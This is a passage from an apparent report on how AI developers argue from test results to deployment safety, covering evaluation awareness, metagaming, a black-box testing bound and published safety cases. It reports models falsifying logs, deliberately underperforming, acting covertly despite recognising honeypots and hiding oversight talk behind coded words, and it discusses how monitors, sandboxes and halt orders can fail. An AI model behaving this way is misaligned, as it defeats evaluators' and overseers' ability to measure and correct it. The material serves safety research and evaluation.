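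This result concerns grading, which a model may also expect outside tests. It came from a training version of o3, so the 87% is not an estimate for the released product. But it shows how much a model's beliefs can affect its behaviour, and why an experiment that varies only the words "this is a test" may miss that effect.

Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of testing is easier than any of these interventions, but much less informative. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a study of 32,000 runs of six models, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness stated in the reasoning did. These are correlations, and no single added clause had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a more direct failure of the method, in which interpretability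 tools showed that a Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without writing about it.

### Reasoning about rewards and oversight

The promise experiment suggests that asking whether a model knows it is being tested may be too narrow. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study the broader habit of metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model is in. A model can do this in training, tests or deployment without deciding which of them it is in. It can also be wrong, for instance by correctly recognising an alignment test but concluding that the test rewards obedience to a dangerous instruction. Hsu and Arnesen linked this kind of mistake to the gap.

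Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of the reinforcement learning that improved its capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which were not part of that training, the share of runs in which the model said it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. On one test, it became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

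The increase depended on the incentives in the scenario. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, reasoning about the evaluation became much more common during training. This increase did not occur when they said that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The awareness rate in one test may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another, even when researchers tell the model in both that it is being evaluated.

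More metagaming did not reliably mean better or worse behaviour. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, metagaming increased during training, but misaligned actions ended up about as common as before. Two other tests moved in opposite directions between the late training version and the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
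| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success of safety training in the first row means the model changed its motives or only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Even written reasoning was hard to interpret, because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight. The researchers spotted this only through extensive reading.

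A model can also behave badly when it recognises a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" but still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed. A developer who assumed that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Removing mentions of tests from training data may not prevent evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a short training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers discarded every example that mentioned evaluation. He expects the same at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

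### A limit on what outside testing can show

These experiments measure how some models reacted to some cues. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how wrong a black-box tester, who sees only a model's outputs, could be in the worst case. The proof compares two models that such a tester could confuse.

Imagine two coding agents. One is safe. The other behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it causes harm. Triggers make up a share ε of the tests and at least a share δ of deployment. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' deployment risks therefore differ by at least δL. The argument has four steps:

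1. The chance that m independent tests include no trigger is (1 − ε)^m.
2. If they include none, both agents produce the same test record, so the tester has to give both the same risk estimate.
3. One estimate can't be right for two different risks. The two errors add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2.
4. The average error over all possible test runs is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m for one of the two agents.

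Srivastava's published bound is half as large:

average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Both versions are correct, but the published proof loses the factor of two because it first turns the estimate into a verdict that the agent is safe or unsafe.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 tests but 1 in 100 deployment tasks, and the unsafe agent runs a destructive command on every trigger, so that L is 1. With 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.01/4 × 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.0023. That is more than seven times the failure rate of 0.0003 that 10,000 clean tests seemed to rule out. The unsafe agent would have about a 90% chance of passing every test, and once deployed it would run about 500 destructive commands in a week of 50,000 tasks.

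| Number of tests | Chance of no trigger | Lower bound on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.0023 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.0009 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.0001 |

More tests help here because triggers do sometimes appear in them. The mathematics is the same whether or not the model recognises a test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that meets snow rarely in tests but on nearly every trip in a snowy region. The developer can test the car in snow. But if the trigger is the model's belief that its work is real, more varied tests won't include it unless the model mistakes some of them for real work. If it never does, ε is zero, so (1 − ε)^m is 1 for any number of tests, and the bound stays at δL/4.

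### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the two agents are indistinguishable on everything except triggers. Real models seldom meet this condition. A model that deletes customers' files without checking will probably be careless in some tests too, and a tester could learn from that. The proof also assumes that a single trigger would expose the unsafe agent, but dropping this assumption only makes the tester's job harder.

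The tester in the theorem has no information from deployment and no reason to think one agent more likely than the other. A developer may have the record of an earlier version or know something about how training shaped the model. The theorem shows that the developer needs such evidence, because test outputs alone can't distinguish the two agents.

The bound is much weaker for an adaptive tester, who chooses each test in the light of earlier results and can try inputs from outside the usual test set. To defeat this tester, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every input has the same chance ε of being one. The resulting bound is

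average error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same figures, that is about 2 in a million, a thousand times lower than before. Triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in deployment as in tests, so they can't produce a large gap.

For adaptive testers, Srivastava obtains a large gap only by adding a cryptographic assumption. The deployment environment holds a secret that lets it produce triggers, and no tester without the secret can find a trigger in a feasible amount of time. This proves that adaptive testing can't always succeed, but the construction is artificial. A model can recognise deployment without any such secret, for example by noticing real colleagues commenting in a repository, and a tester can copy features of that kind.

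### What internal probes add

Srivastava also considers a tester with a probe that detects when the model is in its trigger state. The probe will make mistakes, but the tester can correct for them if their rates are known:

share of triggers = (share of inputs flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the probe detects 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 10% of other inputs. If it flags 10.8% of deployment inputs, the estimated share of triggers is 0.008/0.8, or 1%. But if the false alarm rate in deployment is 11%, the probe will flag 11% of inputs even when there are no triggers, and the formula will give 1.25%. To estimate rare triggers, the developer has to know the probe's error rates in deployment very accurately, which requires a transfer argument of its own.

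The theorem's estimate also uses samples from deployment, so it can't replace a forecast made before release. Under Srivastava's formula, about 1.5 million deployment samples and as many test samples are enough to estimate D with this probe to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough. If the developer can grade deployment runs reliably, counting the failures in about 18,000 of them gives the same precision.

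Before release, a probe is more useful for estimating a, the share of tests that the agent recognises. The developer can then calculate the bound on U from only the tests that the agent seems to have taken for real work. If the probe missed some recognised tests, the bound would be too low, because the developer would count those tests as informative when they aren't.

### How the measured cases compare with the worst case

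Nobody has shown that a current model matches Srivastava's unsafe agent. Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut in 7% of runs that announced a benchmark, so tests revealed the behaviour, though they understated it by a factor of about five. The two copies of o3 differed by a factor of about ten. For the six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the difference was in the opposite direction.

These cases all involve common behaviours, and measuring the effect on rare ones takes far more runs. If recognition halves a failure rate of 6 in 10,000, a developer would need about 78,000 runs with an added line and 78,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With 10,000 of each, the developer would expect three failures in one set and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

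The experiments also leave out the most important comparison, which is with a model that is sure it is in real use. They add a line about testing, so they only compare a model that may suspect a test with one that has been told it is in one. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, discuss a model that treats every situation as a possible test and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. They call that certainty deployment awareness and note that nobody has measured it rigorously. Such a model would behave equally well with and without the added line, so the experiments would measure no effect.

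Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. The models therefore probably didn't often write about being in real use, but the checks could not detect whether a model recognised this without writing it down.

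### Making tests and deployment harder to tell apart

In the theorem's terms, a developer can reduce the possible gap by making triggers less common in deployment or more common in tests. More realistic tests contain more triggers. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Developers can go further by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classed replays as tests about as rarely as real conversations.

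Developers could also give models less information about how tests work. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering descriptions of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight from pretraining data. Cam thinks this would make metagaming less useful, but says the case for filtering still relies heavily on intuition. Hobbhahn's training run suggests that filtering alone may not be enough, although that run removed material from a much later stage of training.

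Brazilek and Ornament instead propose making deployment look more like a test. A model would then have fewer chances to act differently because it is sure its work is real. But doubt about whether the work is real could make some models less careful. If a coding agent believes that a customer's database is probably a prop, it may see less reason to protect it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns of a similar effect with harmful requests. A developer would have to measure how this doubt affects each model before relying on the approach.

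## How published AI safety cases argue from tests to deployment

Published AI safety cases seldom bound the gap between tests and deployment, calibrate an alarm for it or forecast it from past conversations, although a developer can do each of these. Most present test results and rely on expert judgement to conclude that deployment is safe. Some published cases are templates or worked examples for imaginary models, and others are companies' accounts of models they use.

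### Failing at something easier than an attack

In November 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues from AISI and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument has four steps:

1. List the ways in which someone could use the model to do serious harm, such as a novice attacking a power grid.
2. For each one, choose proxy tasks that need some of the same skills but are safe to run, such as breaking into a practice system.
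3. Decide how to run them, including which tools the model gets.
4. Show that the model does badly.

If a model fails at a task that is easier than a real attack but requires the same skill, it can't carry out the attack. This kind of argument is strongest when the tests are easier than real use. For the coding agent's developer, easier tests weaken the safety argument, because an agent that handles easy test tasks safely may still act unsafely on customers' harder ones.

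Linking the proxy task to the attack requires a judgement about which skills the attack needs. An attacker may find a route that doesn't need the skill the model lacks, or build better tools than the testers had. Attackers can also keep trying. If the model fails all 50 independent attempts at a proxy task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

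Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who study safety assurance at the University of York, raise another objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The template includes the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and supports it with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The evidence comes from proxy tasks and the claim is about real attacks, so the missing step is the transfer argument.

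### From the effort of a jailbreak to expected harm

Safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, as Long explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). A case about misuse has to deal with people who are trying to defeat the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Red-teamers, who attack the system on the developer's behalf, first measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how far that effort would deter real attackers and how much risk remains.

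A simplified version shows how the numbers fit together:

extra attacks per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people who try each year, and s is the share who get past the safeguards. Each of those people succeeds with probability p₁ if the model helps and p₀ if it doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people try and 5% get past the safeguards. If the model's help raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it adds 0.045 attacks a year, or about one every 22 years. If someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) and half of the 1,000 people get past them, the model adds about one attack every two years.

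Clymer and colleagues propose updating the estimate throughout deployment so that the developer notices such a change quickly, which is an advantage over a case that rests on one round of tests. But the estimate is reliable only if red-teamers' effort is a good guide to attackers' effort, and the other inputs depend heavily on expert opinion. If N, s and p₁ − p₀ could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

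### Four claims about scheming

A model that schemes covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, many of them at Apollo Research, set out four claims that a developer could try to support:

- The model isn't capable of scheming.
- The model isn't capable of causing serious harm by scheming.
- Safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to get round them.
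- The model is aligned closely enough with its developer's intentions.

The four claims need different transfer arguments. For the two inability claims, the developer has to show that the tests brought out the model's full ability. To test the safeguards claim, a red team can have the model attack the safeguards as hard as it can, so the result depends less on whether the model would choose to misbehave. The alignment claim is the hardest to test because it is about what the model does when it believes the consequences are real. Balesni and colleagues treat evidence of alignment as a supplement to the other three arguments, and say that developers have not yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind any of them.

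### A DeepMind case and its outside reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. It ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that a model that doesn't succeed on them is "almost certainly" incapable of such harm in real deployment.

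Six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, and build counter-cases, arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

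The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They found the same pattern for situational awareness. The evidence lost most of its strength when extended from tests to deployment, and DeepMind did not quantify the remaining doubt or explain why it was acceptable.

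The reviewers judged evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it 50% of the time, because the test is narrow or the model hides what it can do. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Five independent failures would multiply them by about 25. But if the same flaw affects all five tests, five failures may provide little more evidence than one.

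The reviewers thought DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could undermine both halves of the argument at once, so two separate reasons for safety would give less protection than they appear to.

The claim's scope was also unclear. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included tools and long-term memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind's own staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. In other industries, engineers settle such questions first. According to Long, they draw a boundary around the system and then state its operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim it is safe. Without these definitions, a reviewer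 has no deployment distribution to compare with the tests.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide the fault. A deliberate fault might get past ordinary checks just as this accidental one did. The reviewers' other example is less convincing because the loss was less than half of their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. In 2012, faulty trading software caused the firm Knight Capital to lose over $460 million in 45 minutes.

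### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Inability arguments are temporary because developers are working to make their models more capable. This matters for Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which makes the qualitative judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on high-stakes settings in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

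METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. If they wouldn't, a finding of low risk would be almost as likely when the risk was high as when it was low, so it would be weak evidence by the reviewers' comparison for DeepMind. METR's own reason for agreeing with the finding relies less on good behaviour in tests, which evaluation awareness can distort. But that reason will stop applying once the models are capable enough, and a sandbagging model could make it hard to notice when that happens.

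METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think that monitoring, one of Anthropic's safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most of these arguments are about using a finished model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, instead addresses whether it is safe to start or continue a reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

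The guidelines call for evidence about three kinds of protection. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets them out for the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻:

- Alignment training: people and AI agents look for flawed training environments that reward cheating, and the company tracks whether models recognise tests and adapt to them.
- Containment: red teams keep attacking the sandboxes and the research systems that host them, and the company stores tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
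- Monitoring: monitors must catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

In a training run, the model changes between the test and the situation the test is meant to cover, so a sandbox that contained last week's version may not contain this week's. Similarly, a monitor's record on known kinds of misbehaviour isn't enough to predict how well it will catch new ones.

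The guidelines handle this more with procedures than with figures. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes up the findings in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

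OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review between stages. The safeguards begin with containment, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring of internal use, then protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds.

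OpenAI can check the 35-second limit where it applies by ordering practice halts, so that figure hardly needs a transfer argument. But the 35 seconds start only when the halt is ordered. An agent that runs one command a second could run 35 more after the order, in addition to everything it did before anyone noticed. Applying results from staff use to customer use needs a much stronger argument, because misbehaviour may be far more common in customer use, as Transluce's comparison of coding sessions suggests.

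| Document | Claim | Main evidence | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template | No unacceptable cyber risk | Failure on proxy tasks | Judgement about the skills attacks need |
| Misuse example | Safeguards keep misuse risk low | Red-teamers' effort | Formula with estimated inputs |
| DeepMind's case | No severe harm from scheming | 16 tests of two abilities | "Almost certainly" |
| Anthropic's report | Low risk from misalignment | Evidence on capabilities, behaviour and safeguards | Overall judgement |
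| OpenAI's guidelines | Safe to start or continue training | Checks on training, containment and monitoring | Review with individual vetoes |

### What the EU asks about external validity

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most advanced models. The chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results must be a good enough proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment. Developers can support this by recording how that environment differs from real use.

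The Code also asks developers to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, to test it with tools and software like those it is expected to have in use, and to reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to reveal an ability, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments.

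For that last consideration, developers could use the kind of record that OpenAI began with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A company that had underestimated a behaviour by a factor of 21 would have reason to use a wide margin next time. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, just as the driving rules don't specify a single accuracy figure for simulators. The Code also lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate" or as ranges of probability and damage.

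Companies still have to decide which models and uses to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's duties under the AI Act and a Californian law, applies its risk process to models released externally. It applies the process to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### The dispute over numbers

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management aims to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level. This is the basic reason to state probabilities in a safety case. If one executive takes a "low" likelihood to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, they can approve the same deployment while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

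Numerical forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was plainly too low. If the company had predicted only that the behaviour would be "rare", it could have claimed success. Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control over AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove.

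There are also good reasons to distrust such figures. The reviewers of DeepMind's case published no likelihood ratios in their main findings, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They added that the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment. A precise total wouldn't settle either question. The simplified misuse formula also gives a figure that looks too exact, since its answer of 0.045 attacks a year could be off by a factor of 27.

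Feakins and colleagues would emphasize how developers build the system. In their comparison, aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the safety argument. They want AI developers to identify hazards early, change the training in response and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system.

This advice is good but harder to follow for a language model than for an aircraft. Engineers know why a wing stays on, but nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from the decisions made in training. Long, who works with the York researchers, argues that applying their methods to highly capable AI soon raises unsolved scientific problems. Ziosi and colleagues also find that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its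 tools and the systems around it.

Advocates of numbers can reply that a company releasing a model has judged the risk acceptable whether or not it states a probability, so it is better to give a range that others can dispute. The reviewers of DeepMind's case partly agree. They avoided point estimates themselves but criticised DeepMind for neither quantifying its remaining doubts nor explaining why they were acceptable. Even when a case lists its defeaters, someone still has to decide whether the ones left open are small enough.

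The sceptics' best answer is that experience can't correct a forecast of catastrophe. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 99% of the time if the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and about 90% of the time if it were 1 in 100. Ten years without one would therefore barely help distinguish between the two estimates. A company can build a good record of forecasting calculator hacking, but it would need another transfer argument to use that record to support a forecast of catastrophe.

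The two sides disagree much less about quantities that a developer can measure, such as how often a monitor misses staged misbehaviour or how quickly a halt order takes effect. Forecasting these quantities and checking the forecasts later is useful even if nobody trusts the final probability, because discovering a weak monitor this way does much less harm than discovering it through an incident.

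When the estimates are poor, a developer can also restrict deployment. A developer who keeps the coding agent away from customers' databases doesn't need to know how often it would damage one. But restrictions only limit harm from the uses they block. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model or its training methods. The AI Security Institute also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

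Westover doubts both kinds of safety case. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to approve. Westover would rather slow AI progress now, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, and meanwhile develop a science of risk assessment. Westover concedes that requiring safety cases could stop development for too long, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first.

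Westover also differs from Feakins and colleagues on flexibility. Westover worries that without a clear standard, auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the value of a safety case lies in fitting the argument to a particular system and setting. A fixed margin for the gap between tests and deployment would be easier to enforce, but it could be too large for one model and far too small for another.

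Cotra, who works with METR, thinks the debate over verifying safety cases has started too early. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce and publish much more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. Anthropic's public report left out examples, which supports this view. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible, and notes that METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face did not include the prompts METR used.

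Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks encourage bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies only to safety cases written at the end to confirm a decision.

OpenAI could use its dissent reports to test some of these views with little extra work. If the training team and the dissenter each wrote down a probability before seeing the other's, the company would learn how much the estimate depends on who makes it. If one estimated 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100 from the same evidence, OpenAI would have good reason to distrust both figures and to find out which assumption explains the difference before continuing the run.

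## A transfer argument worked through with numbers

Published safety cases mostly rely on judgement to infer deployment behaviour from test results. The invented example below shows how the coding agent's developer could quantify that inference. The developer wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 customer sessions will include an unauthorised destructive action, such as deleting a folder the agent had no permission to touch. Customers run 50,000 sessions a week, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one such session every two weeks on average.

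The developer's evidence comes from replaying 300,000 sessions that customers ran with the previous version. The new version redoes part of each session with simulated tools, and the developer detects no destructive action.

| Premise | Factor | Upper bound per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 replays had no detected failure | | 1 |
| The grader catches at least 80% of failures | ÷ 0.8 | 1.25 |
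| No type of session is more than 3 times as common in deployment | × 3 | 3.75 |
| Sessions fail at most 5 times as often in real use as in replays | × 5 | 18.75 |

The developer can therefore claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 5,300, which would allow about nine destructive actions a week. Supporting the desired claim would take 18.75 times as many clean replays, or about 5.6 million. A more faithful replay environment would reduce that number, but even a perfect one would leave the bound at 3.75 and require about 1.1 million replays.

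### Where the first three figures come from

The first row is the zero-failure bound. Its main defeater is that sessions from the same customer may be alike. If the replays come from 30,000 customers, and each customer's ten sessions always pass or fail together, every bound in the table is ten times higher.

The developer can plant failures to measure what share of them the grader catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers inserted faults into records of medical agents' work on 162 tasks and checked whether language model judges could tell the faulty versions from the correct ones. They also measured how often the judges missed the most harmful faults. If the coding agent's developer plants 100 destructive actions, the grader has to catch at least 87 to show with 95% confidence that it catches 80% or more. The defeater is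 that planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's raw count is generally biased because of both kinds of error. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a small set of cases with known answers, then adjusts the failure rate that the judge may report:

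adjusted limit = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × original limit

With a detection rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 1% and an original limit of 1 in 100,000, the adjusted limit is 1.00079%. Nobody could measure the false alarm rate accurately enough to distinguish 1.00079% from 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expert labels with many labels from a judge, but such methods suit more common failures. For the coding agent, people would have to check the 3,000 or so replays that the grader flags, and "no detected failure" means that they found no failure in any of them.

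The factor of 3 limits the density ratio for each type of session, and unlike the other figures, the developer can enforce it. If database migrations make up 5% of the replays, the developer can stop accepting new migrations when they reach 15% of real sessions, and can block any type of session that the replays don't include. The defeater is a change in the tasks within a session type.

### A fidelity margin from past forecasts

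The factor of 5 allows for differences between a replay and real use of the same kind. The developer can calculate it from earlier forecasts by dividing each real rate by its forecast. A ratio above 1 means the replay was too optimistic. With 60 of these ratios as a calibration set, the conformal rule for 95% uses the ratio at rank 61 × 0.95, rounded up, which is the 58th from the lowest. If the next ratio is exchangeable with the past ones, it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 58th. In this example, the 58th ratio is 5.

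Williams and colleagues have a record of this size from OpenAI's three releases, and most of the forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. But if the developer counts only the 20 blind forecasts, under the rule it uses the highest ratio, the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. That factor would raise the coding agent's bound from about 19 to 79 in 100,000.

Sixty ratios from three releases are also weaker evidence than they seem. A fault in the replay software can distort many behaviours at once, so errors within a release may be more alike than errors from different releases. If each release counts as a single case, the developer needs at least 19 releases for the rule to give a finite 95% margin.

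Past forecast errors usually include the effect of input shift, so also multiplying by the density ratio partly counts that shift twice. This is cautious but makes the bound looser than necessary. The developer can isolate the fidelity error by replaying the new model's own sessions after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

The margin doesn't cover a new kind of catastrophic failure, because its ratio isn't exchangeable with the past ones. The past behaviours are in the record because people had noticed them and could count them. A catastrophe could depend on an ability no earlier model had, and if replays can't produce it at all, its ratio is infinite. Calculator hacking is a mild warning of this, since it was the one significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over that period.

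### How confident the developer can be in the total

The sampling bound, the grader's detection rate and the fidelity factor each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the developer can claim only 85% confidence that all three are right. The density ratio adds no further chance of error if the developer enforces it.

For 95% joint confidence, the three chances of error can total at most 5%. If the developer divides the 5% equally, the fidelity factor has to be the highest of the 60 ratios. If that ratio is 21, the final bound is about 107 in 100,000. The developer would do better to keep the 58th ratio (the third highest), which uses 4.9 of the 5 percentage points, and hold the other two figures to higher confidence. The sampling bound then rises from 1 to 2.6 in 100,000, and the grader has to catch all of 35 planted failures. This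 gives a final bound of about 49 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 2,000.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the same addition rule, known as the sum of doubts, to part of the cyber template. That part has seven components, and each needs about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the components are independent, gives nearly the same requirement. They point out that a more thorough case, with more claims, tends to have lower total confidence. The coding agent's developer could raise its stated confidence just by leaving out the fidelity premise, so these totals are a poor way to compare safety cases.

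Doubt about the argument itself can matter more than any of the factors. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million, and thinks it is 1 in 100 if that is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Such doubt is reasonable even about careful assessments. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong such assessments can be.

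Suppose the developer runs all 5.6 million replays without a failure. A reviewer is 90% sure that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions, but thinks it would be 1 in 1,000 if a premise is false. The reviewer should expect about 11 failures per 100,000 sessions, and more replays of the same kind would hardly change that. Strigini suggests looking for backup claims that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. If the agent's permissions let it destroy data in only 1 of every 10,000 sessions, the reviewer's estimate falls to about 2 failures per 100,000.

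### Test recognition as a separate premise

The table has no factor for evaluation awareness, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't behave more safely when it recognises a replay. If the agent never fails in replays it recognises, the right multiplier could be about 1.1 (if it recognises 10% of replays) or 100 (if it recognises 99%). A developer who doubles the bound to be safe therefore has no grounds for choosing 2 over another multiplier.

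This premise needs evidence from an intervention. For example, the developer could build replays in which the agent often exceeds its permissions, then raise and lower its awareness of being tested by changing its activations. If the agent exceeds its permissions in 20% of 2,000 runs under each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. This result would rule out a large effect of test awareness on this behaviour.

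The developer would still have to argue that awareness affects destructive actions in the same way, since these are too rare to test directly. If reviewers don't accept that argument, the defeater stays open and the top claim remains unsupported, however confident the developer is in the other parts.

### Staged release as evidence

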